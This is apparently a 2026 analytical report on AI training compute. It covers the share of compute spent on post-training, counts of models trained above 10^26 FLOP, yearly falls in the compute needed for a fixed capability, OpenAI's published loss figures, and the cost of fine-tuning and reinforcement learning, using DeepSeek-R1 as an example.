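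Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary. Scaling up post-training added little to total compute only while post-training was a small part of it, and OpenAI was about to receive many more chips, so Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. It said that shortages of good pretraining data or of reinforcement learning tasks could prevent this. By Epoch's later estimate, the prediction was right, and GPT-6 Astra took at least twice as much compute as GPT-4.5, even if GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10^26 FLOP. You had also expected no pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is just under that figure, but its error is easily large enough that the true value could be above it.

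### How reinforcement learning has changed the total

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning as the stage where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. The 6ND rule needs a small change for this stage because the model writes its own training text. Writing an attempt takes 2N FLOP per token and learning from it takes another 6N, for a total of 8N per token if the developer uses every attempt once.

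By that formula, DeepSeek would have had to generate and train on about 11 trillion tokens, or more than a billion attempts of 10,000 tokens each, for reinforcement learning to match the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. In practice, developers throw some attempts away, which raises the compute needed per useful token. Chips also run less efficiently when a model generates one token at a time, so reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the chip-hours than of the FLOP.

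The best public figures for its share are rough:

- Before the first reasoning models, all of post-training took about 1% of the compute. For DeepSeek-V3, it was 0.2% of the chip-hours.
- In Epoch's example of a model trained with the new methods, post-training takes $2 million out of $22 million, or 9%. The chip-hours of MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning would be a similar fraction of everything DeepSeek spent on V3, though these are two different models.
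- For the leading models of 2026, there is no good figure. It could be half or more.

The last of these is an extrapolation. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of the total and pretraining stayed constant, post-training would reach 9% after four months and 50% after eight. The next tenfold increase would multiply the compute for the whole run by more than five, which is why Epoch wrote in September 2025 that such growth could hardly last much more than a year. If post-training's share is now around half, an estimate that covers only pretraining misses about half the compute.

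Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to tell where one model's training ends and the next one's begins. OpenAI's o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, according to figures reported by 机器之心, which suggests that OpenAI built all three on much the same base model. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic also keep pretraining their existing base models, and guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. If so, the compute for Fable 5.2 includes most of the compute for Fable 5.

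### The final run and the rest of research

These estimates cover only the training that produced the released model. Developers spend much more on experiments, failed runs, data generation and models they never release. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projected spending, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, including the final training runs.

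GPT-4.5 probably cost between $200 million and $500 million to train, which is 4–10% of the 2024 total. GPT-5 cost less than GPT-4.5, so its share of the 2025 total should be under 6%. Each share covers only one flagship model. OpenAI trained several other models in those years, so the share for all final runs together would be higher.

Counting chips gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second each, those chips could have done all of GPT-6 Astra's training in 16 days. That is 4% of the fleet's yearly compute, or about 8% of its yearly research compute if OpenAI uses half its chips to serve users. A flagship model's final training run therefore probably takes 5–10% of a leading developer's yearly research compute, though nobody outside the companies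 can check this directly.

The share may be even smaller at Anthropic. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million at Grok 4's rate, or $210 million at a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Most of this year's Claude models would then each have cost at most about 2% of that quarter's spending, although the spending also covers serving customers. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it. But he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10^26 FLOP.

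Developers use much of their experimental compute to work out what to do in the final run. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said a developer wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a large run. xAI may have had more compute than know-how when it trained Grok 4. It pretrained the model on an unusually large scale, yet Grok 4 wasn't clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks xAI tried to "brute force their way to a result".

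If the final run is 5–10% of the research compute, a newcomer who already knows the recipe could reproduce the model with a twentieth to a tenth of the compute the first developer used. For a model of 10^26 FLOP, that would mean paying $100–210 million instead of $1–4 billion. The real saving is probably smaller, because some of the first developer's research went into other models and wasn't necessary for this one. The newcomer would also need some test runs and would make mistakes. Even if that doubled its compute, it would need only 10–20% of the original amount.

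But few newcomers are in that position. DeepSeek has published much of its method, but the developers of the leading closed models have not. A newcomer could learn parts of their recipes by hiring their staff, and would have to find the rest by experiment. A recipe may also require synthetic data from a larger model, which the newcomer would have to get access to or train first.

### How many models have passed 10^26 FLOP

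Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected how many models would take more than 10^26 FLOP to train. At the time, Grok-3 was the only clear case. Epoch first projected the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010, and drew a growing number of models from that distribution. Epoch counted only notable models with a new training run of their own, so DeepSeek-V3 and the R1 model built on it count as one.

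| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | about 80 | 528 |

A month earlier, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch's median is much more bullish, with over 200 models above 10^26 FLOP only about a year later.

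With a few weeks left before the first date, the known models fall well short of 30. Grok-3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra are above 10^26 on Epoch's estimates, GPT-4.5 probably is, and Claude Opus 4 may be. Our World in Data shows that the seven largest estimates all belong to models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. If Epoch still puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, all seven must be higher, so at least eight models are above 10^26. That is close to the conservative scenario. The true number could be much higher because so many of the newest models have no figure, but Anthropic's statement rules out several that an outsider would otherwise have counted.

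The largest training run has also grown more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch's median scenario has growth of 4.6 times a year, which would have taken the record from Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to about 5 × 10^27 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra took less than a fifth of that. In Epoch's conservative scenario, growth is also slow because investment levels off, but Epoch finds that spending on compute is still growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The developers have the money and chips for larger runs than they are known to have done, but have used most of these resources for experiments and for serving users.

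## How fast does the compute needed for a fixed capability fall?

The training compute needed to match an existing model falls several-fold every year. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Estimates for pretraining alone are closer to threefold. After three years, a threefold rate cuts the requirement by a factor of 27 and a tenfold rate cuts it by a factor of 1,000.

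Most of these estimates count only marginal compute. Part of the measured fall therefore comes from reusing existing models, and nobody knows exactly how much.

### What the rates measure

A compute efficiency gain is the factor by which better algorithms or data reduce the training compute needed for the same capability. If an old method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a capability and a new one needs 10^24, the gain is 10. Multiplying a run's actual compute by the gain gives its effective compute, which is the compute the old method would have needed for the same result. A run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP.

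Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the minimum compute needed to train a model to a capability that some model already has. Analysts can measure it from existing models. For example, later models matched the capability GPT-4 showed in March 2023 but used less training compute.

Progress at the frontier, meaning how far better methods raise the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute, is harder to measure. An analyst has to know what the old methods would have achieved with more compute than anyone gave them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses how AI companies work this out, using made-up numbers. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It then extends the scaling curve of its 2025 methods to find how much compute they would have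 needed to match the 2026 model. If they would have needed 10^26 FLOP, the gain for the year is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.

Followers can catch up faster than the frontier advances because they know the goal is reachable, may learn how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Training on those outputs, called distillation, doesn't extend the frontier. Epoch AI points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't make new ones possible at 10^25 FLOP.

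### About threefold a year in pretraining

The standard estimate for pretraining comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from DeepMind's formula for the loss and replaced the parameters N and training tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

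Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the growth rates to estimate. If g_N is positive, a model of fixed size performs as if it had more parameters each year. Likewise, if g_D is positive, a fixed amount of training text has the effect of a larger amount each year. Because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 12 months and effective data every 28 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

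Ho and colleagues fitted this model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores for predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that did well at predicting the scores of models left out of the fit. In that version, effective compute doubles every 8.4 months, which is growth of 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to three. The 95% interval is about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. A later calculation with updated data, cited by Epoch AI, widens the range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

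The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at a given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth could be up to nine times slower. Epoch's essay, whose author worked on the original study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The data end in 2023 and deliberately exclude post-training, so they can't show what reasoning models changed.

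### Faster catch-up since 2023

Aaron Scher's estimate from December 2025, which Epoch AI includes in its comparison, is much higher. Scher measured catch-up progress directly, in four steps:

1. Take Epoch's compute estimate for each model, keeping only those graded "Confident" or "Likely", and its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
2. Pick a score level, such as 20, and go through the models that reach it in order of release. Keep a model only if it took less compute than every earlier one.
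3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. The slope gives the yearly fall for that level.
4. Repeat for every fifth point on the index up to 65, and combine the slopes.

The median slope is a 16-fold fall per year. A mean of the slopes on the logarithmic scale, with weights that Scher chose by judgment, gives 57-fold, or roughly 60. The compute needed would then halve every two to three months. But individual levels differ enormously:

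| Score level | Models on the line | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold |
| 40 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1-fold |

Each line has so few models that one of them can change the slope completely. At level 10, removing a single model can change the rate to anything from 1.2-fold to ten-million-fold a year. Short gaps between releases can also produce unrealistic rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch notes that this would be a rate of 5^12, or 244-million-fold, a year.

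The line for level 20 is more reliable. It is based on eight models, and dropping any one of them leaves the rate between 8-fold and 33-fold. It is also more relevant to GPT-4, which scores 21.5.

A critic objected that Scher's result depended heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3. Their developers, the critic argued, had made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, so later models could easily match them with less. When Scher reran the analysis without either model, the weighted mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the objection was wrong but preferred the median, because one or two models had still moved the mean quite a lot. The median does seem the better measure, since leaving level 45 out of the weighted mean would cut it from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

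Other objections are harder to answer with a rerun. Developers of later models are more likely to have trained for these benchmarks, and the questions have had more time to leak into training data. The index also contains many tests of agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and hardly anyone was training for that in 2023. An old model can therefore score badly on the index without being much worse at what its developers were aiming for.

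The scores also don't account for the extra computation that reasoning models do while answering. Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models shows how large this effect can be. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23, an 11-fold reduction, and did better with its reasoning switched on. But it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older model, and by Scher's estimate the cost of running the tests rose from about $3.40 to $38. Scher thinks this matters little for dangerous capabilities, since the absolute cost per task is small. It matters much more for a company serving millions of users.

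Taking other evidence into account, Scher's overall estimate was a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Scher and the critic also made forecasts that could be checked. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9. The critic predicted that a year later a score of 65 would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% range from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23. These forecasts imply falls of nearly 13-fold and 20-fold, so the two were much closer than their argument suggested.

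The date has passed, but nobody appears to have published the outcome. Settling it would require a small recent model with a reliable compute figure and a score on the same version of the index. Training a model with 3 billion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take almost exactly the critic's 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

### How the other estimates compare

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and others, puts many benchmarks on a common scale and reaches a central estimate of sixfold a year. Its main method assumes a simple relation:

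capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The constant k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of a developer's algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes from the same family, which are made with similar methods, gives an estimate of k. The equation then gives b for every other model, and the rise in b over time shows how fast methods improve. If tenfold more compute added 10 points and b rose by 8 points a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall by a factor of 10^0.8, or about sixfold, each year.

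The main weakness is the paper's estimate of k, which is based on only 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. If that estimate is too low, the paper overstates how much compute a given improvement is worth. The paper also tried Scher's more direct method, which gave a central estimate of tenfold and results from 2-fold to 400-fold, but considered it less reliable. Scher replied that this method at least used more models. Neither method has enough data to settle the question.

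| Estimate | Training covered | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *Rosetta Stone*, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher's overall view, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

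"Mostly pretraining" describes only the compute figures. The benchmark scores in the last four rows also include gains from post-training, which is one reason those rates can be higher.

Reasoning training may account for much of the gap between threefold and tenfold. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. A tenfold gain spread over two years is a factor of 3.2 a year. Multiplying that by the threefold rate for pretraining gives 9.5-fold a year, very close to Epoch's best guess. This reconstruction is rough, but if it is right, the rate will fall back unless developers keep finding improvements as large as reasoning.

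### What GPT-4's level should cost after three years

The rates are easier to judge when applied to a particular model. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and March 2026 was three years after its release:

| Yearly fall | Compute needed in March 2026 (FLOP) | Example of a training run that size | Chip rental at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.8 × 10^23 | 3.6 billion parameters, 36 trillion tokens | $1.6 million |
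| 10-fold | 2.1 × 10^22 | 1 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens | $44,000 |
| 16-fold | 5.1 × 10^21 | 1 billion parameters, 850 billion tokens | $11,000 |
| 60-fold | 9.7 × 10^19 | 1 billion parameters, 16 billion tokens | $200 |

The last row rules out 60-fold as a lasting rate for general capability, because nobody can train a rival to GPT-4 for as little money as three years at that rate would imply. Scher's weighted mean, whatever it measured, can't have applied to GPT-4's full range of abilities over those three years.

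Real models that match GPT-4 on at least some tests give lower rates. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 in December 2024 with about a sixth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed fell 2.8-fold a year. In April 2025, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which was already ahead of the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which the threefold rate predicts for March 2026, so the implied rate is 4.7-fold a year. Both rates could be too low, because the two models are better than GPT-4 at many things and their developers weren't trying to match it with as little compute as possible.

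The smallest model to score higher than GPT-4 on Scher's index is EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, released in July 2025. Training its 1.2 billion parameters on even 12 trillion tokens would take only 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/240 of what GPT-4 took, which would mean that the compute needed fell about tenfold a year. But a model this small can store far fewer facts than GPT-4, and it probably scores higher because the index rewards step-by-step reasoning. Someone might reasonably prefer it to GPT-4 for help with mathematics, but not for questions about medieval history.

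The rate depends on how much of GPT-4's ability a developer wants to match. A three- to fivefold yearly drop in compute fits these models best for broad ability, but a tenfold yearly drop is plausible for reasoning tests.

Epoch AI gets a similar result from a comparison that starts with GPT-3. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on the MMLU exam. Epoch uses the scores of OpenAI's models without reasoning to estimate that compute efficiency improves two- to fivefold a year.

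### A few big changes, or better data

These rates are surprisingly high given how little the design of language models has changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, but both are Transformers, the kind of network built around attention. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the methods used for DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than those used for GPT-2.

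Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find where the gains came from. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Because the gains overlapped, the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network, compared with the 21.7-fold advantage predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

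They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Chinchilla correction to the ratio of training tokens to parameters also matters more in larger runs. The other changes they tested at several scales gave roughly the same benefit at each.

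Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 compute levels and account for a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The move to Transformers contributes 352-fold and the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total.

Part of the threefold yearly rate may reflect the growing benefit of one invention, the Transformer, as compute budgets increased, rather than a steady flow of new inventions. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then invented nothing, but kept building larger models, measured efficiency relative to the LSTM would still have risen every year. A developer with a small budget would get much less of this benefit.

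This conclusion relies on a long extrapolation. The experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, but the conclusions extend to 10^23. Over that range, small errors in the slopes produce very large errors in the result. Epoch AI quotes a total reduction of more than 20,000-fold from a simple extension of the same curves, about six times the paper's figure.

Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right about the past, their two big changes can't explain why reaching GPT-4's level takes less compute now than in 2023. GPT-4 was already a Transformer, and Ho and colleagues calculate that the Chinchilla correction reduces compute only two- to fourfold at the scale of frontier models. GPT-4 may also have already benefited from that correction.

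Steven Byrnes reaches a similar view of the algorithms in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that, beyond the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have probably improved compute efficiency by less than tenfold in total since 2018, or about 30% a year, which compounds to a factor of 2.2 over three years. He puts other improvements in separate categories, including better data, techniques for handling long texts, and software that makes fuller use of the chips. Such software saves money and time but doesn't reduce the FLOP count, and its gains are limited because no chip can run above its peak speed.

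For this reason, Byrnes doubts a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers might call that a 1.5-fold gain, but the company just has a larger cluster running at the same utilisation as before. Counting both the new chips and the recovered utilisation would count the same progress twice. Byrnes acknowledges having no experience of training language models, and the criticism depends on an interpretation of a short public statement by Amodei.

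If the algorithms contribute so little, the obvious alternative explanation is better data. To test this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7-fold. These gains were mostly independent, so they should multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

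The early collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, about 9 billion tokens. By 2025, developers of open datasets were crawling the whole web and using trained classifiers to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. Small models benefit a lot from this because they have little room for useless material. Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less, and that strict filtering can harm them if it leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of what better recipes achieved, since much of that work went into making very large runs possible.

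Byrnes's check on a real model gives a similar figure. Nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, can train a model for $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, whereas OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from software optimisation, 5-fold from learning algorithms and 8-fold from data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, and together they give a 40-fold reduction over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. This split is a guess, but even if the whole saving came from algorithms and data, the number of operations would have fallen only 2.5-fold a year.

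Small-scale evidence therefore suggests that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about twofold a year, which is slower than nearly all the estimates from published models. Scale could explain part of the difference, and post-training could explain more, because neither Patel and Han nor Gundlach and colleagues included it.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which contains the first long series of loss figures from a leading developer. It reports the loss (log-perplexity) of OpenAI's base models on text they had not seen in training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76.

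Most of the recent improvement came in a short period starting around February 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then began to fall with GPT-5.3. In an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate.

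gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that delayed scaling explains most of the jump in how fast loss fell, so the jump doesn't have to mean that methods are improving seven times faster. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply all that research at once and also use the chips it had been accumulating. The next big improvement followed five or six months later, enough time for another large training run of three to four months.

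The compute estimates make this explanation plausible. By DeepMind's formula, the 45-fold increase in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra would on its own remove about 43% of the avoidable loss. That would account for the whole fall from 0.91 to 0.76 if the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test text were about 0.56. Better methods may still have contributed, because nobody outside OpenAI knows that minimum and the model at 0.76 may not have used the same compute as Astra. The compute efficiency gain therefore can't be calculated from the loss record unless OpenAI also publishes the compute for each model.

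The test may also distort the trend. OpenAI used a fairly small set of text from its own codebase, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions another possible problem. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even when a model predicts the same text equally well. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change could account for some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4.

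Capability indexes don't show the same break in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Loss on fixed text doesn't measure that ability. GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the improvement coming from reinforcement learning.

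Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on Epoch's capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. About half of the recent progress in open models therefore came from something other than a better base model, and estimates based only on pretraining loss don't include that progress.

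### Why the estimates can't isolate training from scratch

Help from earlier models can improve a model at a fixed pretraining loss, and it can also lower the loss. Epoch AI notes that analysts usually record only marginal compute, which leaves out the compute used to train a teacher model. The compute saved by using a teacher therefore looks like better software. Suppose one company trains a model from scratch with 10^25 FLOP, and a second uses that model's outputs to train an equally good one with 10^24. The data would show a tenfold gain, even though training from scratch might still take 10^25 FLOP.

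Many developers don't say which of their models are distilled, so leaving out all distilled models isn't possible and can't solve this. The *Rosetta Stone* paper excludes known distilled models, and its results hardly change when they are included. That could mean that distillation contributes little to the trend, or that the remaining group contains so many undisclosed cases that the two groups don't differ much. The public data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

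Scher thinks estimates of how fast others catch up should include distilled models, because newcomers will normally have earlier models to learn from. This is a good argument for marginal compute if the newcomer has access to those models, but developers can restrict it. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. An estimate that includes distilled models is too optimistic for cumulative compute, or for a developer who has to start with nothing.

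The best evidence on training from scratch comes from before chatbots were common and from controlled experiments. Ho and colleagues' data, which end in 2023, show the compute needed for a fixed capability falling 2.7-fold a year. Patel and Han trained every model from random weights and found a 1.9-fold annual fall, although the classifiers that select modern web text are a form of help from earlier models. If the compute needed falls twofold a year, reaching GPT-4's level would have taken 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in March 2026. If it falls threefold, that figure is 7.8 × 10^23. Training a model like GPT-4 from scratch in 2026 therefore probably takes around 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used.

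## How much compute does it take to build on an existing model's weights?

Building on an existing model's weights can take anywhere from less than a thousandth of the compute used to train that model to more than 100% of it. Fine-tuning on examples takes the least. Reinforcement learning has typically taken a few per cent of the original compute, and continued pretraining anything from 1% to about 100%. DeepSeek turned DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 with about 5% of the chip-hours it had used for V3. But developers now add much more compute than they used to. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says it put three times as much compute into an open Chinese model as the model's own developer had.

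### Why trained weights are a head start

A model with random weights has to learn spelling, grammar and common facts before it can learn anything specialised. Nearly every text task needs this knowledge, and a trained model already has it in its weights, so further training only has to teach what is different about the new task.

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured this head start by training models to write Python, some from random weights and others from weights pretrained on English text. They then calculated how much extra Python a model with random weights would need to do equally well:

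D_T = 1.9 × 10^4 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning data, N is the number of parameters, and D_T is the number of extra characters of Python that would have helped as much as the pretraining did. For a model with 100 million parameters and a million characters of Python, D_T is about 250 million, or 250 times the real data. With 100 million characters of Python, it is about 570 million, less than six times the real data. The benefit of starting from existing weights therefore shrinks relative to the new data as a developer gets more of it. For small models with a lot of Python, pretraining on English made the result slightly worse.

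### Fine-tuning on examples

To fine-tune a model, a developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict the answers. The compute follows the 6ND rule, with one more factor for the number of passes over the data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D × passes

Fine-tuning can take only about 0.1% as much compute as pretraining, even with a large dataset. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all, according to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It went through them two or three times. With 37 billion active parameters, that took 1.9–2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3's pretraining. The share was similar for InstructGPT, the 2022 model in which OpenAI taught GPT-3 to follow instructions. OpenAI reported 4.9 petaflop-days for fine-tuning the largest version, or 0.13% of the 3,640 for training GPT-3.

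Many developers use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of adjusting all the weights. They freeze the original weights and, for each large matrix, train two thin ones whose product is added to it as a correction. For example, a square matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has 67 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has an 8,192 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 8,192 matrix, which together have 262,144 weights, or 0.4% as many.

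LoRA cuts compute by only about a third, from 6N FLOP per token to about 4N, because it skips only the half of the backward pass that works out how to adjust the frozen weights. Its main benefit is lower memory use, since the training software stores several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. Hu and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021). They cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 by two thirds, but training ran only about 25% faster.

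### Reinforcement learning and the cost of DeepSeek-R1

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. Many developers also run the attempts through an older copy of the model to keep the new one from drifting too far from it. This adds 2N to the usual 8N FLOP per token, for a total of 10N if they train on every attempt once.

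DeepSeek made R1 in five steps:

1. It ran reinforcement learning directly on V3's base model. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read.
2. It cleaned up some of R1-Zero's solutions, with help from V3 and human annotators, and fine-tuned the base model on them.
3. It ran reinforcement learning again, with a reward for keeping to one language.
4. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other kinds, and fine-tuned on all of them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, points out that this step began again from V3's base model.
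5. It finished with reinforcement learning on a broader set of prompts, partly to make the model more helpful and safer.

DeepSeek published the cost of the whole process on its H800 chips:

| Part of the work | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Share of V3's GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.6% |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.5% |
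| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 | 5.3% |

The $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model, V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A company that also had to train the base model would have spent about 20 times as much as one that could download it. The total leaves out earlier experiments, which DeepSeek ran on older chips with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters.

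R1-Zero took more than two thirds of the GPU-hours, but none of its weights ended up in R1. DeepSeek used it to find solutions worth training R1 on. Distillation is attractive because a developer who could get such solutions elsewhere would save most of the compute.

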